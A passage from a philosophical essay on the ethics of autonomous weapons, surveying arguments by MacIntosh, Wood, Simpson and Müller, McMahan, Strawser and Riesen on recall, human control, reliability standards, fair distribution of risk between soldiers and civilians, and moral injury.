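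MacIntosh's scheme leaves hardly any room for this freedom. If the commander must always choose the option with the highest expected moral value, then, ties aside, each killing is either required or wrong. Yet we ordinarily think that a soldier who is entitled to shoot a man may also spare him, and does no wrong either way. MacIntosh could answer that restraint can be programmed. A commander might, for example, tell a weapon to spare fleeing soldiers, even though the law lets her attack them. But she would then be showing mercy to a category of people before anyone had seen the particular man being spared.

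### What the act of killing can teach

MacIntosh finds a related objection in "Equity and Mercy" (1993), by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. As he reports it, a person may learn something moral when she acts on a decision. For example, someone plans to kill a man because she thinks justice requires it. When the time comes she cannot face it, and she concludes that justice requires something else, perhaps mercy. She now sees any death as more terrible than she had thought, even though she doesn't expect more people to die than before. If a machine does the killing, she may never learn this, or may learn it too late.

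MacIntosh grants that some actions teach us such things, and says that we should then either keep the weapon recallable or find a way for the machine to learn from the experience and perhaps call off its own attack. He denies that this applies to every action. A commander may already know the horror of killing, and the mere possibility that she will learn something new is not evidence that she will. If that possibility were enough to stop her, she would have to rethink every decision and could never act. She can also learn afterwards, by visiting the scene, talking to witnesses and to relatives of those affected, and studying film of the attack. MacIntosh prefers that she learn this way if she might be "excessively squeamish" before the mission is over.

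The point about bare possibility is a good one. Learning afterwards is less satisfactory, because it helps the next person but not the man already killed. Calling the reluctance squeamish is also somewhat circular, because the commander assumes in favour of her plan that the reluctance isn't insight, which is the question in dispute. Scharre's sniper team did not shoot the girl who was reporting their position, and few people would call them squeamish.

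MacIntosh could reply that people sometimes hold back when they should act, and regret it. A commander with long experience might have evidence about which of her hesitations to trust. That evidence would justify ignoring some of them in familiar kinds of attack, such as shooting down missiles, but it would give less support to ignoring them the first time an army sends a machine to kill people in a village.

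### Letting the machine think again

When a decision needs to be reconsidered, MacIntosh doesn't assume that a person should do it. He cares more about whether the decision is right than about who or what makes it. Machines are fast and do not tire, so one that could detect morally important changes and adjust to them might review the decision better than a person.

No machine can do this for everything that matters in war, but MacIntosh suggests that some might learn. In his robot-training case, an army is trying to teach a robot to make better moral decisions, and events force it to test the robot in a real battle. Letting the robot learn may have a higher expected moral value than having a human on hand to review its decisions. MacIntosh had already described this case in a 2014 draft, *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*. In the published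 version, he adds that once one robot has learned, the army can copy what it learned into others, so a single lesson may improve many future decisions.

This is the least convincing of his cases. The robot learns partly from its mistakes, and in a battle some of those mistakes are wrongful deaths. The people it kills have not agreed to take part in its training, and other people benefit from it. It is also unclear why the robot could not learn with a human reviewer present, whose corrections would help to teach it. The case also fits badly with the 2016 article, in which MacIntosh says that people should let a device choose its own behaviour only when it can do the right things for the right reasons, at least in the settings where they expect it to operate. A robot that still needs training in moral decisions cannot meet that condition.

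### Mines and sentries

Landmines, which can go on killing long after a war, look like a counterexample to MacIntosh's approach. He replies that mines are wrong because the people who lay them make no provision for reconsidering the decision, though they can predict that it will need reconsidering when the fighting stops, if not before. He does not think the problem is the absence of a person at the moment a mine explodes. He would accept mines that decay into something harmless, or that armies arrange beforehand to deactivate and collect.

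He therefore allows an army that is short of soldiers to use an autonomous weapon to guard a remote power installation. The weapon must be good at harming only the enemy, or the location must make it virtually certain that nobody else will come near. For instance, only an enemy might have reason to approach during a certain period without the code that disarms the weapon.

States have tried something like MacIntosh's remedy. Under the 1996 version of the UN protocol on mines, no more than a tenth of the antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Ten live mines out of ten thousand would meet this standard. The standard also does not protect people who come near in the first month, such as a deserter who wants to surrender. MacIntosh's near-certainty that only enemies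 will approach does not cover him, because he is an enemy when he sets out and may have regained his protection by the time he reaches the fence.

### Whether humans still need to be in control

In most of these cases, a person has decided to kill, and with some care, but has done so in advance. Wood (2026), a philosopher who defends a similar view, concludes from this that weapons with humans out of the loop can still be under meaningful human control. People exercise that control by limiting where a weapon goes, how long it operates and what it may attack. Wood says explicitly that he has not shown such control to be unnecessary.

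Wood's example is a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. A careful officer would keep it away from farms and building sites, or release it at night, when the enemy's tanks are out and farmers are unlikely to be. She could also set it to switch off after an hour. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks humans need to be in the policy loop, and that a longer interval before impact calls for more precautions.

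Wood also rejects the tracking condition, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use to argue that autonomous weapons escape human control. A thermostat does not respond to its owner's moral reasons, but the owner still controls the temperature, and was careless if a visitor with a medical condition falls ill because the office is too cold. Similarly, a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun and is grossly negligent. This is a fair point about the word "control", but it makes control easier to establish and less reassuring. An officer might control her weapon in Wood's sense and still kill people she had no right to kill. Like MacIntosh, Wood assumes that the people who use these weapons act in good faith.

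Devitt likewise proposes "advance control directives", by which people would decide beforehand what a weapon may do and remain responsible for it. They would first need to learn from exercises and trials how it behaves. In a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) doubt that early control is enough where there are civilians. They call the Dutch approach "deeply problematic" there because no human restrains the weapon after deployment. But they resist a single strict rule for every weapon, and think that milder control may suffice for some defences against rockets and missiles. This distinction fits the difficulty of recalling a weapon in time, since conditions change faster in a crowded street than in the sky above a warship.

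Unlike Wood, MacIntosh would let a commander leave the decision whether someone has to die to a machine, if the machine were so sophisticated that it was in effect a moral agent. Only handing over that decision would make human control of the killing unnecessary, and no such machine exists. Wood would not even allow weapons that keep learning in the field, because the people who released them would no longer have ultimate control over the programs they follow. For the weapons that armies actually have, MacIntosh's cases support having a human decide in advance, and the commander has to set limits tight enough that the decision is still a good one when the weapon strikes.

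## The view that autonomous weapons can distribute risk fairly

However tightly a commander limits an autonomous weapon, it will sometimes kill people who are not liable to be killed. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks armies may accept this as long as fewer people die than if humans did the fighting. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) want a defence that does not depend on comparing numbers of deaths. In just war theory, saving more lives elsewhere does not normally cancel a person's right not to be attacked. Robert Sparrow, their most important opponent, shares this assumption but objects that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the killings. Simpson and Müller try to show that an army may use a weapon that occasionally kills the wrong people, provided that it distributes the risk fairly.

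### How reliable a weapon has to be

Simpson and Müller begin with the example of a bridge. A collapse may kill people, so an engineer has to build the bridge robustly enough, a public official has to inspect it, and drivers have to respect the posted limits. The required degree of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call the *tolerance level*, depends on what the bridge costs, how useful it is, how much harm a collapse would do and who would suffer it. For a bridge, it might cover temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, a life of 100 years, earthquakes up to magnitude 5 and vehicles of up to 5 tons.

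Who is to blame for a collapse depends on its cause. A driver who takes a 7-ton truck across has only himself to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, he is at fault, and probably the inspector is too. If the engineer met a legal standard and was blamelessly unaware that it was too lax, the responsibility is public. Simpson and Müller conclude that no one is at fault for the deaths if the river rises to a height expected only once in 300 years, because a bridge strong enough to withstand it would have used resources that were better spent elsewhere.

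A regulator can't tell from a single bad result whether a drug is reliable enough. Suppose the malaria drug mefloquine is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in a thousand, and a patient called Andy hallucinates. The regulator still has to look at everyone who took the drug, and at how well it protected them from malaria. The manufacturer knows that the drug will harm some people, so it is responsible for what happens to Andy and may owe him compensation. But it is not to blame if the drug is reliable enough and valuable enough to sell.

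An autonomous weapon would have a tolerance level, a standard for how reliably it must attack only legitimate targets. Public authorities would have to regulate the weapon's design and manufacture, and would be to blame for wrongful killings if they failed to. Engineers would be to blame if they built a weapon that fell short of the standard and it killed someone unjustly as a result. Commanders would be to blame for killings that resulted from using the weapon outside its approved conditions. Simpson and Müller describe the remaining failures, which the standard did not require anyone to prevent, as "outside" the tolerance level, although an engineer would call a permitted defect "within tolerance". They think nobody is to blame for these failures, because we cannot blame people for failing to do what morality did not require of them.

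The question is then whether morality permits any such failures. A tolerance level is *strict* if it demands absolute reliability, so somebody is to blame for every civilian the weapon wrongly kills, unless that person has an excuse. If the level is not strict, an army might permissibly use a weapon that attacked, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants. The law could still be stricter than morality. Simpson and Müller suggest that holding someone legally liable for every failure might do much to reduce unjust deaths, even if nobody was morally at fault.

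In practice, a weapon would need more than one reliability figure. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* points out that even a rifle has no single level of reliability, because it jams more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and may jam more often still in a sandy desert. A weapon that recognises fighters can go wrong in many more ways. A licence based on trials in open country would be a poor guide to how often the weapon would attack civilians in a market town.

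### A right can be infringed without being violated

In Simpson and Müller's view, killing someone in war is unjust only if it violates his right, so a weapon can kill a civilian by mistake, against his right not to be attacked, without the death being unjust. They draw on a distinction from the philosopher Judith Thomson. As they use the terms, someone who acts against another person's right *infringes* it if the act is permissible and *violates* it if he ought not to act that way. In Thomson's example, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. If turning it is permissible, the bystander infringes that worker's right without violating it.

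A death that the tolerance level did not require anyone to prevent would then only infringe the victim's right. The comparison with the trolley is imperfect because the act that kills the worker also saves the five, whereas an attack saves nobody when a weapon mistakes a farmer's truck for a gunner's. Only the earlier decision to use a weapon that rarely makes such mistakes can be justified. This is a respectable form of argument, since we justify driving and vaccination in much the same way, but its success here depends on whether the risk was fair to the farmer beforehand.

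The argument also has the odd consequence, illustrated by the malaria drug, that whether the farmer's death violated his right depends partly on what happened to strangers. If the weapon makes twice as many mistakes as the standard permits, half of the resulting deaths exceed the limit, but nobody can say whether his is one of them. It is probably better to say that the army wronged everyone it exposed to the excessive risk.

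### Cars that only Toads can drive

Simpson and Müller then raise an objection to their own view. If country B sends autonomous weapons against country A instead of soldiers, B's soldiers are safe, but A's civilians face a new risk of being killed by a malfunctioning machine. They did not consent to this risk, they gain nothing from it, and no compensation could make up for losing their lives. B seems to have protected its soldiers by moving risk onto people who have no part in the fighting. Simpson and Müller compare this to a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads have cars and the Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk. Whenever a car ran over a pedestrian in that world, somebody would be to blame, and it would usually be a Toad.

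They make the objection more precise with a principle from James Lenman's *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008). Lenman works within contractualism, a moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, on which a principle must be justifiable to each person it affects. Under Lenman's Precaution Thesis, people who put others at risk must take all reasonable precautions against harming them, and must do so in a way they could justify to each person at risk by that person's own reasons. Minimising the total harm is not enough, because the precautions must aim at the safety of each person.

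The difference appears in an example where 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death if nobody intervenes. Policies E and F come from Lenman, and Simpson and Müller add G and H.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
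| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

Policy F leads to nine fewer deaths than E, so a simple utilitarian would prefer it. But it raises the risk to one million people fivefold, from two expected deaths without any policy to ten. The other 19 million become much safer, but that gives the one million no reason of their own to accept the policy. If autonomous weapons resemble F, with A's civilians as the million at higher risk, the Precaution Thesis rules out any weapon that is less than perfectly reliable.

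### The dam and the two conditions

Simpson and Müller think this objection uses the wrong baseline. A's civilians are in a war, and without autonomous weapons they would face a risk of unjust death from an all-human force, which Simpson and Müller call *r1*. They call the risk to the same civilians from a force that includes autonomous weapons *r2*. If *r2* is lower than *r1*, the weapons make the civilians safer too.

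Suppose a council builds a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam creates a new danger for the villagers, because it might collapse and drown them. But if they are less likely to drown with the dam than without it, they have good reason to want it. The Toads' cars would also seem easier to justify if the Toads had previously raced horses through the lanes and trampled more pedestrians than their cars hit.

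On this view, autonomous weapons resemble policy G. B's soldiers correspond to the ten million who no longer face any risk, and A's civilians to the ten million whose risk falls. G treats the two halves unequally, but nobody is worse off than under E, and half the population is better off. Simpson and Müller accept that H would be fairer than G and that the Precaution Thesis requires H where it is available. They think nothing like H is available in war, because a machine can remove all risk to B's soldiers but not to A's civilians. Rejecting G anyway would keep everyone at a higher risk for the sake of equality. By the same reasoning, they say, Oskar Schindler should have rescued nobody because he couldn't rescue everyone.

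Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions. The risk r2 must be lower than r1, and it must be as low as is technologically feasible. The more demanding condition sets the tolerance level. Suppose an all-human force would unjustly kill 50 civilians in a campaign. A force with autonomous weapons that would kill 30 meets the first condition, but it fails the second if engineers could get the number down to 10. If they could get it no lower than 60, the army must not use the weapons.

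The second condition needs some interpretation. An army can always reduce the risk to zero by not attacking, so the condition has to take the military aim as given. It can hardly require armies to wait for the best weapon imaginable, because a better sensor is usually a year or two away and civilians remain at r1 in the meantime. It is also unclear how much an army must spend. The cost of a bridge helps to set its tolerance level, but "technologically feasible" leaves cost out. If cost does count, somebody has to weigh the deaths of a few against savings for many, which is the sort of calculation Simpson and Müller hoped to avoid. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that contractualists can avoid it.

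Simpson and Müller expect some weapons to pass, most obviously in the air, under water, in space and on nearly uninhabited land. They also thought it feasible that weapons would be able to distinguish tanks and artillery from ordinary vehicles by heat and shape within a decade. Such weapons could patrol the border of eastern Ukraine against Russian armour, or hunt pick-ups with mounted machine guns in parts of Syria where Islamic State was known to operate. They admit that fighters would soon learn to use camouflage and that some would use human shields, so the software would have to account for proportionality. Sparrow partly agrees in *Robots and respect*. He thinks using autonomous weapons against insurgents or infantry in towns is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. But he finds that the objections he reviews first do not rule out restricted roles against particular kinds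 of target, and he then looks for a deeper objection.

Meeting both conditions would not be enough to justify a weapon, and Simpson and Müller leave open whether r2 would generally be lower than r1. But they oppose a ban. When experts on artificial intelligence called for one in an open letter, Simpson responded in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, arguing instead for regulation and serious efforts at domestic and international arms control.

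### Whose risk has to fall

A weapon's mistakes will endanger some of A's civilians more than others, though Simpson and Müller write as if all of them faced the same risk. A machine that looks for pick-ups with guns mounted on the back is more dangerous to a plumber with pipes on his truck than to someone who doesn't drive a pick-up.

Suppose a region has one million civilians, each facing a 1 in 10,000 risk of unjust death from an all-human force, which gives 100 expected deaths. With autonomous weapons, the risk to 900,000 of them falls to 1 in 30,000, giving 30 expected deaths. The other 100,000 are men who resemble fighters or drive similar vehicles, and their risk rises to 1 in 5,000, giving 20 expected deaths. The average risk has halved, so r2 looks well below r1, but the risk to these men has doubled. The case has the same problem as policy F, and it fails the Precaution Thesis for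 the reason Simpson and Müller themselves give.

They could answer that r2 must be lower than r1 for every civilian, or at least for every identifiable group. That would fit with *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp 2015), which defends standards that protect people who would otherwise stand to lose from a risky activity, and that sometimes redirect part of the benefit to them. An army could meet this requirement by not using the weapon against pick-ups, or by keeping it out of districts where many civilians drive them. The weapon would then kill fewer fighters, but the men who drive pick-ups could no longer complain that they were put at greater risk to make their neighbours safer.

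It is hard to say how finely to divide the population. If nobody knows which civilians the weapon tends to confuse with fighters, every civilian can expect to become safer. Once engineers discover the pattern, the men it tends to misidentify have a complaint. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* describes a general problem of this kind. Judging a policy by each person's prospects beforehand can let information about who will be affected make a moral difference that it should not make, while judging it by outcomes gives implausible verdicts about ordinary risks that everyone shares. For weapons, judging by known prospects would also give an army a reason not to test too closely. The condition should therefore apply to any group that reasonable testing would reveal, whether or not the army has done it.

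Even if autonomous weapons make civilians safer on average, a civilian may still be killed, and his family may ask for compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that contractualists who judge risks only by people's prospects beforehand have trouble explaining why victims of useful but risky activities should be compensated. Simpson and Müller have an answer in Thomson's distinction between infringing and violating a right, because compensation can be owed for an infringement even when nobody did wrong.

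### An unjust war as the baseline

The comparison with the dam is also weak because B chooses to send the all-human force, whereas nobody sends the floods. If B is invading A without a just cause, its soldiers should not be there, and it can't justify one way of killing A's civilians by pointing out that it would otherwise have killed more of them. A burglar who brings a pistol instead of a shotgun may have made the family safer, but he still isn't justified in threatening them. He did have a reason to choose the pistol, and B likewise has a reason to prefer the weapon that kills fewer civilians, even though it should not be attacking at all.

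Simpson and Müller's argument is less neutral than they claim on whether Walzer or the revisionists are right about who is liable to attack. On Walzer's view, r1 is the normal risk of war, whichever side imposes it. But McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, holds that unjust goals do not count at all towards justifying harm to innocent people. A revisionist can therefore accept the argument only for the side whose cause is just.

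Even on that side, A's civilians benefit only in a limited sense. McMahan counts a civilian as an expected beneficiary of military action if it reduces her overall risk of harm compared with no action. For example, a government might plan to kill 50 of 100 prisoners, chosen at random, during a humanitarian intervention. A rescue that would kill five of the 100 as a side effect would raise each prisoner's chance of survival from 50 to 95 per cent. All of them are expected beneficiaries and have reason to accept the risk. A's civilians usually have no such reason when B attacks A in self-defence. The autonomous weapon makes them safer than B's infantry would, but they would be safer still if B did not attack. McMahan thinks that imposing risk on such bystanders is harder to justify than imposing it on beneficiaries.

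The baseline can also differ from place to place. B may consider a valley too dangerous for its soldiers, so that r1 is close to zero there. If B sends autonomous weapons into the valley because it is willing to lose them, residents face more risk than before, even if the weapons are more accurate than soldiers.

### Safer alternatives

Simpson and Müller's argument works only if nothing like policy H is available. They compare a force that includes autonomous weapons with an all-human one, but an army usually has other options. It might use a remotely piloted drone or another weapon with a human in the loop, which would keep B's soldiers about as safe as an autonomous weapon would. If human approval also prevented some mistaken attacks, A's civilians would be safer, and nobody's risk would have to rise.

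Simpson and Müller observe that drones redistribute risk in the same way as autonomous weapons and should also be less dangerous to civilians than an all-human force. They do not directly compare drones with autonomous weapons, but their second condition seems to require it, since an army that removes a human who would have made the weapon safer has not taken all reasonable precautions. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) adopts this more demanding comparison. It argues that a state is obliged to use autonomous weapons once they obey the laws of war as well, on average, as drones and other weapons with a human in the loop, because this would spare soldiers psychological and moral harm. This standard is better than r1 where drones are available, but an average can again hide whose risk rises.

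An army would still have a case for autonomous weapons where it cannot keep a human in the loop, for instance under water or where the enemy jams radio links. But it could also let soldiers bear some of the risk in those places. Suppose that clearing a valley with an autonomous weapon would kill ten civilians and none of the army's soldiers, while a patrol that went close enough to check its targets would kill five civilians and lose five soldiers. If as many soldiers as civilians are at risk, sending the patrol is like policy H, because the total number of deaths stays the same and each side bears an equal share. By Simpson and Müller's own account of the Precaution Thesis, B should send the patrol. B can refuse only if it may put the lives of its soldiers before those of enemy civilians.

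### Soldiers' lives and enemy civilians' lives

Philosophers have debated the fair distribution of risk mostly in connection with human soldiers. McMahan uses "priority of combatants" for the view that soldiers may impose risks on enemy or neutral civilians to avoid a greater risk to themselves, or on some versions even a smaller one. The traditional view is that soldiers must accept the greater risk, up to some limit.

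In 2005 the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin published a doctrine for fighting terrorists who operate among civilians. As McMahan quotes them, they called a soldier "a citizen in uniform" whose life is as precious as anyone's. They held that a state is responsible for protecting people under its effective control, and that where it lacks such control it need not endanger its soldiers to spare the terrorists' neighbours. After Israel's war in Gaza in 2008–09, Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit attacked this doctrine. In one of their examples, soldiers come under fire from a rooftop. Margalit and Walzer say the soldiers should try to get close enough to find out who is inside, or to aim at the fighters on the roof, rather than pull back and call for an air strike that may destroy the building.

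In The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin denied holding the view Margalit and Walzer ascribed to them. The Israeli army had made more than 150,000 telephone calls to warn people living near its targets. Kasher and Yadlin agreed that an army must make sacrifices to reduce harm to civilians, but not that these must include endangering its soldiers. Margalit and Walzer answered that some people always stay behind after a warning, because they are old or ill, look after someone who is, fear looters or have nowhere to go. An army has to find out whether anyone remains, which will probably put its soldiers at risk.

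The two sides also disagree about what a state owes to foreigners. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* attributes to Margalit and Walzer the principle that a commander should judge harm to enemy civilians as he would judge harm to citizens of his own state. Kasher and Yadlin object that this would rule out all harm to bystanders, since a state does not accept such harm when it deals with criminals at home. But Margalit and Walzer claim only that when soldiers attack, the citizenship of the people they endanger is irrelevant. In their exchange with Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, they grant that the United States owes its own citizens health care, schools and police protection that it does not owe Afghans.

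Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, again deny that they demand "zero risk" for soldiers. They distinguish justified from excessive risk. If a soldier asks what justifies the danger his state sends him into, the state can answer that he is defending its citizens. They think the state has no compelling answer if he asks why he should face additional danger to sort terrorists from neighbours the army has already warned. The question is especially pressing for Israel, where most soldiers are conscripts. A reader's letter in The New York Review of Books similarly argued that death or injury is an occupational risk for professional soldiers but not for civilians the state has called up.

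McMahan's reply to the earlier doctrine also bears on this argument. He imagines that his mother sends him on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself even if bystanders get hurt. Her duty to protect him does not give him permission to harm them. In the same way, a state's duty to its soldiers cannot permit them to do more harm to civilians than they could otherwise justify. If a state may not ask its soldiers to bear the risk of a mission, it may not impose that risk on foreigners either, and it may have to give up the mission. This seems right, because what a state may demand of its soldiers does not determine what they may do to other people.

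McMahan gives two main reasons why soldiers should usually accept the extra danger. One is that taking risks is their job, as it is for firefighters and police officers. A passer-by who rescues someone from a gang may protect himself by choosing a method that slightly injures the victim, but a police officer should accept an injury himself if it would be less serious than the victim's. McMahan thinks this duty extends to most conscripts in a just war, because they would generally have had a duty to enlist. His other reason is that a soldier who protects himself with an attack that kills civilians is doing harm, while one who holds back only allows harm to himself, which is usually easier to justify.

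McMahan's position has exceptions. People whom an intervention protects can fairly bear some of its risks, and an army may need to preserve its soldiers to win a just war and prevent more wrongful killing. McMahan gives no figure for how much risk a soldier must accept. But outside these exceptions, B could not simply choose the weapon that spares its soldiers over the patrol that spares A's civilians.

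Simpson and Müller side with McMahan in rejecting the priority of combatants. They say this makes their own task harder, because if combatants did have priority, an army might sometimes use autonomous weapons even when r2 was higher than r1. Rejecting that priority also has a consequence they do not discuss, because r1 depends on how much risk the human soldiers take. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO pilots bombed from high altitude, out of range of Serbian guns. None of them died, but McMahan points out that they killed more civilians than they would have by flying lower.

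Suppose that in a campaign high-flying pilots would kill 30 civilians, autonomous weapons would kill 20, and low-flying pilots would kill ten but lose three of their own. If the pilots ought to have flown low, the right value for r1 is the risk from ten deaths, because an army should not be able to justify using autonomous weapons by pointing to how recklessly its soldiers would otherwise have fought. The weapons then fail Simpson and Müller's first condition, since they would kill twice as many civilians as the low-flying pilots.

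Machines could sometimes remove the need to choose between protecting soldiers and protecting civilians. In the rooftop case, an army could send a robot up the stairs to see who is inside, and have it hold fire until the fighters were clearly visible, even if they destroyed it first. Kasher and Yadlin could hardly object to risking a machine, and the civilians in the building would get the care that Margalit and Walzer demand. A remotely controlled robot would work as well as an autonomous one as long as its operator could see through its camera. If the walls blocked the signal, the army might have reason to let the robot decide when to fire, but Simpson and Müller's second condition would then require engineers to make it hold fire for at least as long as the operator would have.

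## The view that soldiers should be spared danger and guilt

Simpson and Müller hold that an army may protect its soldiers with machines only if enemy civilians also become safer. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that a commander wrongs soldiers by exposing them to danger for no good reason. He made this argument in 2010 about remotely piloted aircraft and did not think it justified autonomous weapons. Others have since extended it to such weapons by counting guilt and trauma among the dangers of war.

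### Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk

Strawser's principle says that someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal should, other things being equal, choose a means that does not expose that person to lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way no safer means could. The full wording, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, also excludes means that violate the demands of justice or make the world worse. An officer breaks the principle if he sends a patrol through a minefield for information he could have got by radio, even if everyone comes back unharmed.

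The crew of a manned bomber may be shot down, but a remotely piloted aircraft can fly many of the same missions with nobody on board. For those missions, the danger to a crew achieves nothing, so it is wrong to order them to accept it. Strawser concludes that armed forces have a duty to use drones for any just action where they can do so "without a significant loss of capability".

Both qualifications limit the duty. If a crew flying over a village would notice civilians whom a camera misses, the risk to the crew is necessary. The action must also be just. UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones* (2012) reports that Strawser began his research suspicious of drones and was surprised by his own conclusion, but still thought that their actual use tended not to be ethical.

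Strawser argued that the principled objections to autonomous weapons are strong enough to override the principle, even though it might seem to require such weapons as well. In a later article, he and two colleagues argued that moral decisions need judgement, which no list of rules can capture, and that a machine can only follow rules. The case for autonomy is also weak for a pilot in Nevada, who is already out of the enemy's reach and would hardly be safer if a machine took over his decisions. It is stronger for soldiers on the ground, and the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* criticises American policy for never mentioning a moral imperative to protect troops with these weapons.

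### Riesen's extension

Erich Riesen, writing on the Blog of the APA, thinks Strawser made his task too easy by considering only lethal risk. Soldiers also come home with depression, post-traumatic stress and guilt. Riesen would therefore forbid a state to expose its soldiers to unnecessary psychological risk or unnecessary moral risk, which is the risk of becoming blameworthy for a wrongful killing. Autonomous weapons would reduce both risks because fewer people would make decisions about life and death. He therefore thinks states have a duty to use them once they match drones in complying with the laws of war, though he accepts that strong enough objections could outweigh this duty.

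Riesen supports the part about blame with an example. An army is considering a drone strike on a house that contains three important enemies and three civilians. Either a commander decides alone, or a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and commanders votes in secret. Riesen assumes that both are equally likely to decide correctly, but he still prefers the panel because its members will share the blame if the strike turns out to be wrong. He argues that sharing blame is better even if the total is the same, just as a hundred people with a slight ache are better off than one person in agony.

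Suppose, for illustration, that the badness of being to blame equals the square of the amount of blame. A commander who bears eleven units alone then has a burden of 121, whereas eleven people with one unit each have a combined burden of 11. But it is doubtful that blame divides this way. If eleven people vote for a massacre, each seems about as guilty as a tyrant who orders one alone. Distress may well divide, since people often feel less responsible in a group, but this is a reason both to use groups and to worry about them.

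Riesen partly sees this. He accepts that a drone pilot who feels less responsible might kill unjustly more often, but replies that an autonomous weapon will behave the same way however its makers feel. That is true once the weapon is in the air. Before then, the engineers who decide how thoroughly to test it and the officer who decides whether conditions are good enough to use it may take less care if each expects to bear only a small part of the blame.

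### The mental health of drone crews

Moral injury is lasting distress after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. It differs from post-traumatic stress disorder, which can follow from fear alone. Drone crews are a useful test of whether physical safety protects people from moral injury. Olsthoorn reports that Peter Lee, a former air force chaplain who studied British Reaper drone crews, believes they may be more emotionally involved in an attack than the crew of a Tornado flying low over the same enemy.

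American health data suggest that physical safety gives soldiers only limited protection from psychological harm. "Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft" (2013), by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber, compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Between 2003 and 2011, the drone pilots had 25.0 new mental health diagnoses or courses of counselling per 1,000 person-years, and the others had 15.9. After adjustment for age, deployments, length of service and earlier mental health problems, the drone pilots' rate was 1.1 times that of the others, which was not a clear difference (confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5).

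Medical records can miss many cases of mental illness, since a pilot who admits to one may lose his permission to fly. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 American drone operators for "An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators" (2014), and 4.3 per cent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with less than 1 per cent in medical records and 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment.

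These figures support Riesen's claim that a safe soldier can still come to harm. They are weak evidence of moral injury itself, because neither study separated guilt about killing from other sources of strain, such as night shifts. If exhaustion is the main cause, an air force could help its crews by hiring more of them.

### Killing without the killer's conscience

MacIntosh considers a case in which somebody must be killed to save many others. A soldier who did the killing might become suicidal, or so coarsened that she was more likely to do evil later. Either would make it harder for her to fulfil her duties to herself and others. MacIntosh thinks a machine should do the killing if it can. He adds that some people in the loop today follow such rigid procedures that they decide nothing, yet still feel guilty about the deaths.

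Some evidence suggests that the psychological harm war does to soldiers also endangers other people. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, which found that those who screened positive for mental health problems were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to behave unethically as those who did not. The survey doesn't show that killing caused the problems. And if a soldier's job consists of following a rigid procedure, giving her back a real decision could spare her this harm, as could replacing her with a machine.

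MacIntosh compares sparing the soldier to the way commanders already leave it to subordinates to choose whom to kill and when. He thinks commanders could not go on making decisions that lead to deaths if they also had to choose each victim. Delegating the choice relieves the commander but harms the subordinate's conscience, whereas a machine has no conscience to harm. However, a subordinate's conscience can also lead him to refuse a bad order, and replacing him with a machine removes that safeguard.

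MacIntosh models his other case on a firing squad whose members do not know who fired the fatal shot. Several operators each launch an autonomous drone at the same target. If they could follow and recall the drones, one operator would discover that his was likely to kill and would call it back. The next would then do the same, and so on. The mission might fail, or the last operator might find out too late and bear the guilt alone. MacIntosh concludes that it may be better not to give the operators the means to find out.

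This shows only that the operators should not each have the power of recall. The army could give it to a commander who watches the whole attack and tells nobody whose drone struck. She could still stop the attack if a child appeared, and the operators would be spared. She would not be spared herself, but she ordered the killing and has less claim to be.

### Whether soldiers must share the danger

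Some critics think soldiers can be too safe. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the legal scholar Paul Kahn argues that killing in combat is traditionally justified because each side imposes risk on the other. In Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015), he writes that "it is the willingness to die that creates the license to kill". On this view, an army that fights without risk loses this justification and must act as a police force does, under stricter rules of engagement and with different institutions to control its use of force.

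In "Torture" (1978), the philosopher Henry Shue suggested that killing in combat could be less objectionable than torture because an enemy soldier, unlike a torturer's victim, has a chance to fight back. Soldiers who face machines may be nearly as helpless as that victim, though Shue was not writing about remote weapons. Christian Enemark, whom the Lowy Institute quotes on drones, holds that without a "relationship of mutual risk", killing cannot have the moral approval that war may give it.

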